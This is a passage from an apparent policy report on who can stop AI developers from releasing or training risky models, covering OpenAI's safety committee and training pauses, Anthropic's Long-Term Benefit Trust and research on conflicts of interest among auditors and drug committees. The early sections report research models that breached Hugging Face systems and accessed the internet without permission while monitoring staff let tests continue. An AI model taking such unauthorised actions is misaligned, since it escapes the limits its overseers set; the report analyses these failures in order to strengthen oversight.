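| Early September | OpenAI releases Astra | Yes |
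| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | About a week after the pause began |

The warnings failed to stop the tests for different reasons. The two employees reached top executives, who put the schedule first. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May decided not to halt the work and did not report the behaviour to its superiors, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The on-call staff in June had the power to end the test but judged that they didn't need to.

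These decisions may look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Security staff see many alerts that come to nothing, and a company that stopped a test for each one would finish few tests. This is a reasonable defence of the people who let the June test continue, but a weaker one for the team in May, because telling a superior takes almost no effort. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's account leaves out its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether deadlines also influenced the staff who saw the later signs.

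More legal authority would not have helped at any of these points, but a rule might have, such as one that suspends a test after a serious alert until someone outside the team allows it to resume. Staff would then have had to justify continuing the test, instead of needing a reason to stop it as they did in practice.

### What is known of the committee's part

Very little is public about what the committee did. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on releasing models such as Astra. He adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents by early September, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. It isn't clear whether the employees' warnings reached the committee, or whether it ordered the later pauses, approved them or only heard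 about them.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, also would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A committee that waits for launch decisions would never have reviewed it. The members could have demanded better monitoring during testing, since their authority extends to safety procedures, but someone would first have had to tell them that the monitoring was poor.

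Astra came out about six weeks after the breach became public, presumably with the committee's consent. The members may have concluded that the new safeguards worked, or been reluctant to delay an important product. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the members' reasons.

On 9 September, shortly after the release, Paul Christiano joined the committee. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem, but that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee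 has given outsiders almost no evidence of that kind about its own work.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, four weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Axios reported that the slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

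The pause in September is better evidence of self-restraint. It followed another incident, in which a research model accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and announced the pause the following weekend, so public anger about this incident can't have forced it to stop. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in its extra safeguards, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to the same summary, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5–10% of its computing resources away from training. Giving up that much training capacity is a real sacrifice for a company racing to build better models.

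But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny by then. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Concealing another incident would have been much riskier than in June, because both the chance of detection and the resulting loss in the earlier inequality had gone up. The pause may show what the company does when it expects people to find out, so it is hard to infer what it would have done a year earlier.

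Chen defended the company's wider record. He said the known break-ins were accidents from one cluster of testing in May and June, under procedures that OpenAI had since dropped, and that it now monitored every training run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That should help in an emergency, although in June the problem was that nobody gave the order. (OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had worked on the breach investigation, which Forlini (2026) covers in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, raises the question of protection for staff who speak up, which a later section takes up.)

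### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a trust controls its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its special Class T share pays essentially nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally expect its members to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from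 the rule.

The trust has only indirect influence over any particular model. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. It expected them to concentrate on long-range matters, such as whether leaders had reason to test future models carefully rather than rush them to market. To stop an imminent launch, trustees would mainly have to rely on replacing directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major corporate actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

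The trust can also lose its majority on the board when a seat is empty. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a LessWrong writer. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, so the board could split evenly, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then break the tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have stopped a project that Amodei and the two other shareholder-elected directors supported.

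### Who can change or overrule the trust

Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the trustees' agreement, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time because Anthropic expected the stakes to rise as its technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a kind of modest experiment, which is a fair argument for leaving a way to fix it. But shareholders could use the same provisions to remove a trust that was working as intended. When loops examined the company's charter in October, it contained no such override, so the details were presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public.

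Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 added another centre of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The founders can use it to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, so they generally can't decide anything by themselves.

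This protects the trust from impatient investors better than it protects it from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of share, which carries votes on a few matters. So the trust can firmly resist Amazon or a hedge fund that wants faster releases, but it is much less able to stop a project that the company's leaders and staff both support.

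Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in late 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The first group had included Christiano. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These trustees and directors may be good at noticing when an executive dodges a question, and Narasimhan works in an industry where a safety trial can end a project. But they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a technical argument for safety is sound.

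Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board. Amodei announced the company's pause on releasing new models in November, and there is no public sign that the trust or the safety committee had demanded it. There is also no known case of the trustees opposing management. They may have had no reason to, or may have done so privately.

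### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trust or foundation above the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Directors at these companies have the usual legal powers, but a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who use those powers in ways he dislikes.

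xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since the status permits directors to put the public ahead of profit without giving the public any way to make them do so.

Founder control can help if the founder wants to slow down. Zuckerberg could cancel a model and no shareholder could outvote him, whereas the head of an ordinary listed company would have to worry about an investor revolt. The danger is that the decision then depends on one person's judgement. The board committees that the Accord calls for would do little to change this at Meta or xAI, because the founder could replace their members too.

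### Staff, investors and the cost of saying no

Directors who want to stop a project have to consider how staff, who are often paid in shares, will react. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee who held $2 million in shares and expected the crisis to halve their value would have had $1 million to protect by signing the letter that called for his return. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly, and nobody can say how much each motive contributed.

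The threat to leave was unusually credible because Microsoft had the money, the computing power and the rights to use OpenAI's technology. Directors who cared about safety also had to consider that halting a project may not make the world any safer if the whole team then moves to a company with fewer safeguards. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants the project to continue. It is probably weaker in most cases than it was in 2023, because few rivals could hire hundreds of people at once and staff can't legally take a company's models with them.

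Staff can also push for more caution. Jacob Coxon drew wide attention when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to protest against what he considered irresponsible development. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they gave employees very little explanation, so even those who worried about safety had no particular reason to support them. A board that stopped a project and showed its staff the evidence might get much more support.

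Investors can have influence without votes. After the flotation, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in shares that don't vote on general matters. Google also finances the company and could tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A delay that cut Anthropic's revenue might therefore also reduce its funding from Google. Several suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

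Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than any single investor. They total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing, but about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The share sales raised about $117 billion, which is enough to cover that first year, so the directors could afford a pause of a few months. A pause of several years would be harder to fund, because Anthropic would still owe these payments without earning revenue from new models. Even trustees who own no shares would have to take that into account, since a bankrupt Anthropic could not pursue the mission they are supposed to protect.

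## Do conflicts of interest bias the judgement of overseers?

Many of the people who are supposed to restrain AI developers hold shares in them, work for them or owe them their appointment. Research on auditors, lawyers and medical committees suggests that such ties bias judgement, often without the person noticing, and that some ties matter much more than others. Very little of this research is about people who oversee AI.

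### Four routes to bias

An overseer can come to favour a company through motivated reasoning, selection, dependence on the company for information, or loyalty.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants. Suppose a safety manager owns $3 million of shares in an AI developer and sees a test result shortly before a launch. The manager accepts the result if it is reassuring, but asks the team to run the test again if it is alarming. Repeating a test is reasonable, but not if it is done only after bad results. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time, a manager who allows up to three attempts will clear that model 49% of the time.

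A company can bias a committee through its choice of members, even if every member is honest, expert and free of financial ties. Suppose 40% of qualified experts think a model is safe enough to release. A committee of five experts picked at random would have a majority for release about 32% of the time. If the company instead picks people it expects to agree, so that each has a 70% chance of favouring release, the figure rises to 84%.

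Even a well-chosen committee can be misled if it depends on the company for information. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them. A committee that hears about eight good tests but not about two bad ones can weigh the evidence it has fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Loyalty and deference affect what people say more than what they believe. Insiders may stay silent about misconduct because they feel torn between their values and their loyalty, according to Schuett and colleagues, or because they fear the consequences. A committee member may also drop an objection because the chief scientist seems so sure.

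| Route | What goes wrong | What could help | Would giving up shares help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | The overseer weighs the evidence unevenly | Removing the stake; making the overseer argue the other side | Yes, in part |
| Selection | The company picks people who already agree with it | Letting someone else choose | No |
| Dependence for information | The overseer sees only the favourable evidence | A right to inspect records and question staff | No |
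| Loyalty or deference | The overseer has doubts but keeps quiet | Secret ballots; protection from dismissal | Only if the overseer keeps quiet to protect the shares |

Rules about money therefore deal with only part of the problem.

### Why sincere people are affected

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that conflicts of interest often bias professionals without the deliberate dishonesty of taking a bribe. Writing after a series of American accounting scandals, they describe a process of "moral seduction", in which professionals don't realise how far their conflicts have compromised them. For example, an auditor who accepts a slightly generous estimate one year may find it awkward to reject a slightly more generous one the next, because that would cast doubt on the earlier decision.

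Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, suggest two psychological explanations. After people argue for a position, arguments for it come to mind more easily than arguments against it. People also dislike feeling like hypocrites, and the easiest way to avoid that is to believe what they have already said.

This limits the effect of penalties. The inequality introduced earlier applies only if someone compares the gain from a breach with the expected loss. An overseer who sincerely believes that a model is safe doesn't see a breach, and so doesn't make that comparison.

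### Two sides of the same lawsuit

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from a series of experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision, and the facts were unclear enough to support either side. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both the same case file. They then asked them to predict what a judge had awarded and to say what settlement they thought would be fair.

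*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the 1993 version of the experiment, which involved 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Participants playing the plaintiff predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the defendant did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. These differences are large relative to the actual award in the experiment, which was $30,560. Participants also remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other.

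*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, tested when the bias arises. Half the participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the others learned it only after reading the file and giving their two judgements. Everyone could earn a $1 bonus for predicting the award to within $5,000. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

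When people knew their side from the start, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When people learned their side only after making their predictions, the gap was about $6,900, which was probably chance, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The design rests on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

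An AI company could have reviewers grade test results before learning which model produced them or whether a bad grade would delay a launch.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side in advance again settled less often, and the way they weighed the arguments explained the difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis using the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The researchers consider the replication a success, though the direction of the effect may be more trustworthy than the size originally reported.

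### Can people correct for it?

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which participants who had learned about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the same lawsuit to 98 MBA students and had half of them do this before predicting the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $4,676 in that half, compared with $21,783 in the other, and the share of pairs that failed to settle was 4%, compared with 35%.

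The technique has had mixed results since then. Stark and Milyavsky had 468 students from 12 American law schools act as lawyers for one side, with prizes of up to $100 for the most accurate predictions. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions, but not in their views about what was fair. When other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases, it did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence. The researchers suggested that lawyers deeply invested in a case may resist such correction.

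This is a reason for an AI safety committee to ask each member to write down the best case against a release, which takes little effort. But the exercise may not help with questions such as "how much risk is acceptable?", which resemble the judgements of fairness that it did not improve.

In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, students with a strong need for clear answers showed more bias than those comfortable with ambiguity. Experience may not reduce bias much. They cite a study of about 2,000 California civil trials in which clients and lawyers had often rejected settlement offers that were better than what they got in court. Lawyers with more years in practice made this mistake no less often.

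### Auditors who lean towards the client

Moore and colleagues recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which a company's accounting was questionable but the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor.

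In one experiment, auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is not huge, but nobody's income depended on the answer and the auditors never met a client. They also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

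The experiment also tested whether it helped auditors to work out the right accounting themselves before they saw the company's version, but this made no significant difference. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors define their own tests and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has chosen. There are good reasons to do that, such as catching risks the company ignored, but this result gives little reason to expect it to remove an auditor's own bias.

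In two further experiments, with 112 members of the public in each, Moore and colleagues paid people to be accurate. Some participants were buyers or sellers negotiating over a fictional company, and others were their agents. Each agent first gave a public valuation to help the client, then a private one that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if the private figure was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by impartial experts.

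| Experiment | Buyers' agents, private valuation | Sellers' agents, private valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' pay schemes varied | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Pay was fixed, but closeness to the client varied | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

In the experiment on pay, the valuations of sellers' agents and buyers' agents were $7.8 million apart. Sellers' agents believed that their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents believed that theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. They knew they were biased, but thought the bias was about an eighth of its actual size. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' valuations, but only 25% were.

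The way agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, valued in their client's favour. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a partisan client biased people more than money did.

The experiment does not show that shareholdings are harmless. It had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and the sums were only a few dollars. The agents had also already taken their client's side in public, so they are more like an executive who has promoted a new AI system and then has to judge its safety than a government tester who never took the company's side.

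### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Disclosure is the most common remedy because it is easy and lets experts with ties keep working. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. Its main experiment used jars of coins and 147 students. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for another student, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned money for guessing accurately.

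In one experiment, students advised other students who were guessing how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the other student's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and in half of those cases a note in large bold type told the other student about this incentive.

| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate |
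|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain suggests they may do this because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning makes it fair to mislead, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

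Because disclosure raised the advice by $4, listeners had to discount it by $4 more to be as well off as before. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict. Another experiment in Cain's dissertation suggests why discounting enough is hard. He asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. He warned some of them that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the misleading figure.

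The coin-jar experiment is better evidence of deliberate exaggeration than of sincere bias. Advisers who gained from high guesses mostly knew that they were exaggerating. They privately valued the jars a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. An AI auditor who honestly overrates a company's safeguards might not respond to disclosure in the same way.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Critics of the original results point out that in real life advisers get feedback, face sanctions and have professional norms to uphold. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure looks most helpful in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That seems a fair objection, though Cain ran the original experiments and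 has a stake in the argument.

Disclosure may be more useful for discouraging people from taking on conflicts of interest. In three experiments by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, published in 2014, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. They accepted fewer when they would have to disclose it, or could choose to. Publishing the shareholdings of an AI safety committee's members might therefore lead some of them to sell, even if the public did not know how much to discount their advice. Disclosure also makes research possible. Economists could study bias in American drug committees because the government made members' votes and financial ties public.

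### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve drugs. The committees' votes are advisory, but the agency usually follows them. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings held between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial ties to the company behind the drug (the sponsor) to members with none.

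She reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean the tie made no difference. The right-hand column below converts her figures for a drug that an unconnected member would have a 50% chance of supporting.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | 54% |
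| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| Membership of the sponsor's advisory board, with no such role at a competitor | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties only to the sponsor clearly leaned towards it, and those who sat on its advisory board leaned towards it very strongly. Members with ties on both sides did not clearly differ from those with none. Their interests may have cancelled out, or companies may compete to hire experts who have a reputation for independence.

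These votes can't show whether payments from a company changed members' judgement, since the company might have invited them onto its advisory board because they already liked its drugs. The difference may not matter much to someone choosing a committee, since the member leans towards the sponsor either way. But it matters a lot for a rule that lets people join once they give up their ties to the company, because someone the company chose for their views will keep those views.

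Choosing AI overseers who have ties to several developers or none might work for a question that divides the developers, such as whose model is safer. It would work less well for a question such as whether all developers should slow down, because they would mostly be on the same side.

In an earlier study, published in 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined whether conflicts changed the outcome of votes. The study covered 221 drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, and only around 1% of members stepped aside because of one. Conflicts were weakly linked to how people voted. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings with a vote on a drug, but it would never have changed which side had the majority.

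This is good evidence that conflicts rarely decided these votes directly. If a committee votes 12 to 3 for a drug and four of the 12 have conflicts, the drug still wins 8 to 3 without them. But members also speak before they vote, and subtracting the conflicted members' votes doesn't account for any influence they had on the others. The result is also weak evidence about a much smaller committee, such as OpenAI's, where one or two members could decide a close vote.

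### Ties on research ethics boards

Research ethics boards are a closer match for internal AI oversight, because hospitals and universities appoint them to review their own staff's experiments. In 2006 Eric Campbell and colleagues reported that 36% of the 574 board members they surveyed at American academic medical institutions had had at least one financial relationship with industry in the year before the survey.

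Some board members had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors. Of these members, 58% said they always disclosed the tie to a board official, while 23% said they never did. About 19% of the same group said they always voted on such studies despite the tie.

About 86% of members said they had never thought another member's relationship with industry had affected a decision inappropriately. The survey did not examine the decisions themselves, so the members may have been right. But colleagues would find it hard to notice bias of the kind found in the laboratory, so these answers are not strong evidence of impartiality. The clearer lesson is that a disclosure rule is not enough if nobody checks whether members follow it.

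### The case for experts with ties

People without ties to an industry may know less about it. This is a serious problem in AI, where a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and many independent evaluators used to work for them. Banning anyone with a past or present tie could leave an impartial committee that is easy to fool.

Suppose an outsider would notice half of the dangerous flaws in a company's safety case and object to them all, while an expert with ties to the company would notice 80% but explain away a quarter of those. The expert would still object to 60% of the flaws, more than the outsider's 50%. If the expert instead explained away half of the flaws they noticed, they would object to only 40%, and the outsider would be the better choice.

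Danielle Li measured the trade-off between reviewers' expertise and their bias in a 2017 study of how the US National Institutes of Health awards research grants. Reviewers who worked in the same area as an applicant were better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but also more biased in favour of their own area. On balance, their expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. However, these reviewers favoured a field of research and were not taking money from the applicants, so the balance could be worse for a reviewer who owns shares in the company under review.

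A committee can sometimes learn from experts with ties to the developer without giving them a vote, by hearing from them and then asking them to leave before it decides. This is less effective if nobody left in the room can tell when an expert has glossed over a problem. Past ties also don't always make someone uncritical. Paul Christiano, for example, used to work at OpenAI but criticised it publicly when he joined its safety committee.

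### Evidence from AI

Research on conflicts of interest in AI mostly concerns funding and the reporting of results. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and such funding was also common among those working on AI ethics. The Abdallas compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They did not test whether researchers with industry money reached different conclusions, so their study shows that conflicts of interest were widespread in this group but not that they biased anyone's judgement.

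*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, gives evidence of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. A few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score is genuine. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high. The website's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit models for private testing. Several of the researchers also had a conflict of interest, because they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The rankings measure how much users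 like a model, not how safe it is, but a company could select among safety tests in the same way.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, comes closest to comparing developers' findings with outsiders'. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 later sources of evaluations. Developers' reporting on subjects such as bias and environmental costs was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. The study measured how much each group reported, not whether developers reach rosier conclusions from the same evidence. In interviews, developers said they often gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sell a product or a law required it, which suggests weak incentives more than biased judgement.

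None of these studies covered the decisions of an AI company's safety committee, trustees or advisers. Few such bodies exist, they seldom publish their votes or reasons, and nobody has a record of their decisions like the one for drug committees.

### How far medicine and law can guide us

AI overseers with a stake in the company will probably show some bias. Researchers have found this bias among students, auditors and drug advisers, and nothing about AI suggests that its experts would be exempt. Good character is probably not enough to prevent it, and overseers are likely to underestimate their own bias. AI safety may be an especially difficult case because the evidence is often ambiguous, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning than a clinical trial with a clear result.

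These studies don't establish how large the bias would be among AI overseers. Participants in the experiments stood to gain a few dollars, while shares in an AI developer can be worth millions. The higher stakes could increase the bias, or make overseers more careful because others are watching. Drug committees also review a finished product using trials run under detailed legal rules, and they learn of some of their mistakes when patients are harmed. An AI committee may judge risks that have never materialised, with less reliable data and little feedback.

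Overseers may also be biased towards finding danger, for example if their organisation raises money by warning about dangerous AI or if they have built a career on predicting it. Excluding people who own shares in AI developers would not prevent this bias.

Researchers could test for this bias directly and fairly cheaply by giving a real safety report, with trade secrets removed, to several hundred qualified people and asking whether the model was safe to release. They would tell half the participants that the developer had hired them and the other half that a government institute had. Moore and colleagues used essentially this design with auditors. A developer confident in its overseers could supply the report.

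## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a good deal in the industries where researchers have measured it. When factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors wrongly passed 29% of pollution readings. A reform that ended both practices and added checks on the auditors' work cut that share to about 5%. AI developers still choose their own outside evaluators, though some evaluators refuse payment from them.

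### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

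Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
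- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect their readings to be checked. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

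| Particle readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, old rules | 7% | 59% |
| Just under the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Just under the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors were apparently making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new rules reduced this but did not end it, cutting false passes by about 80% across all pollutants.

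In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. So the better terms didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Higher profits don't explain much either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

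The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. An accurate report of very high emissions could therefore lead to a severe penalty.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would be less effective if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment would achieve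 little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. An AI company that copied only one of the four changes should not expect the same result.

### Factory inspectors and bond raters

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, studied nearly 17,000 audits of a different kind, which Western brands commission to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid overtime. It found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. Auditors also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

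The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits may really have had fewer violations. The finding about repeat visits raises a problem for AI, though, because an evaluator who spends months inside a developer learns where to look but may also come to like the staff or trust their explanations. Short and colleagues' results suggest that the auditing organisation should retain its knowledge of the developer but change the individual evaluators.

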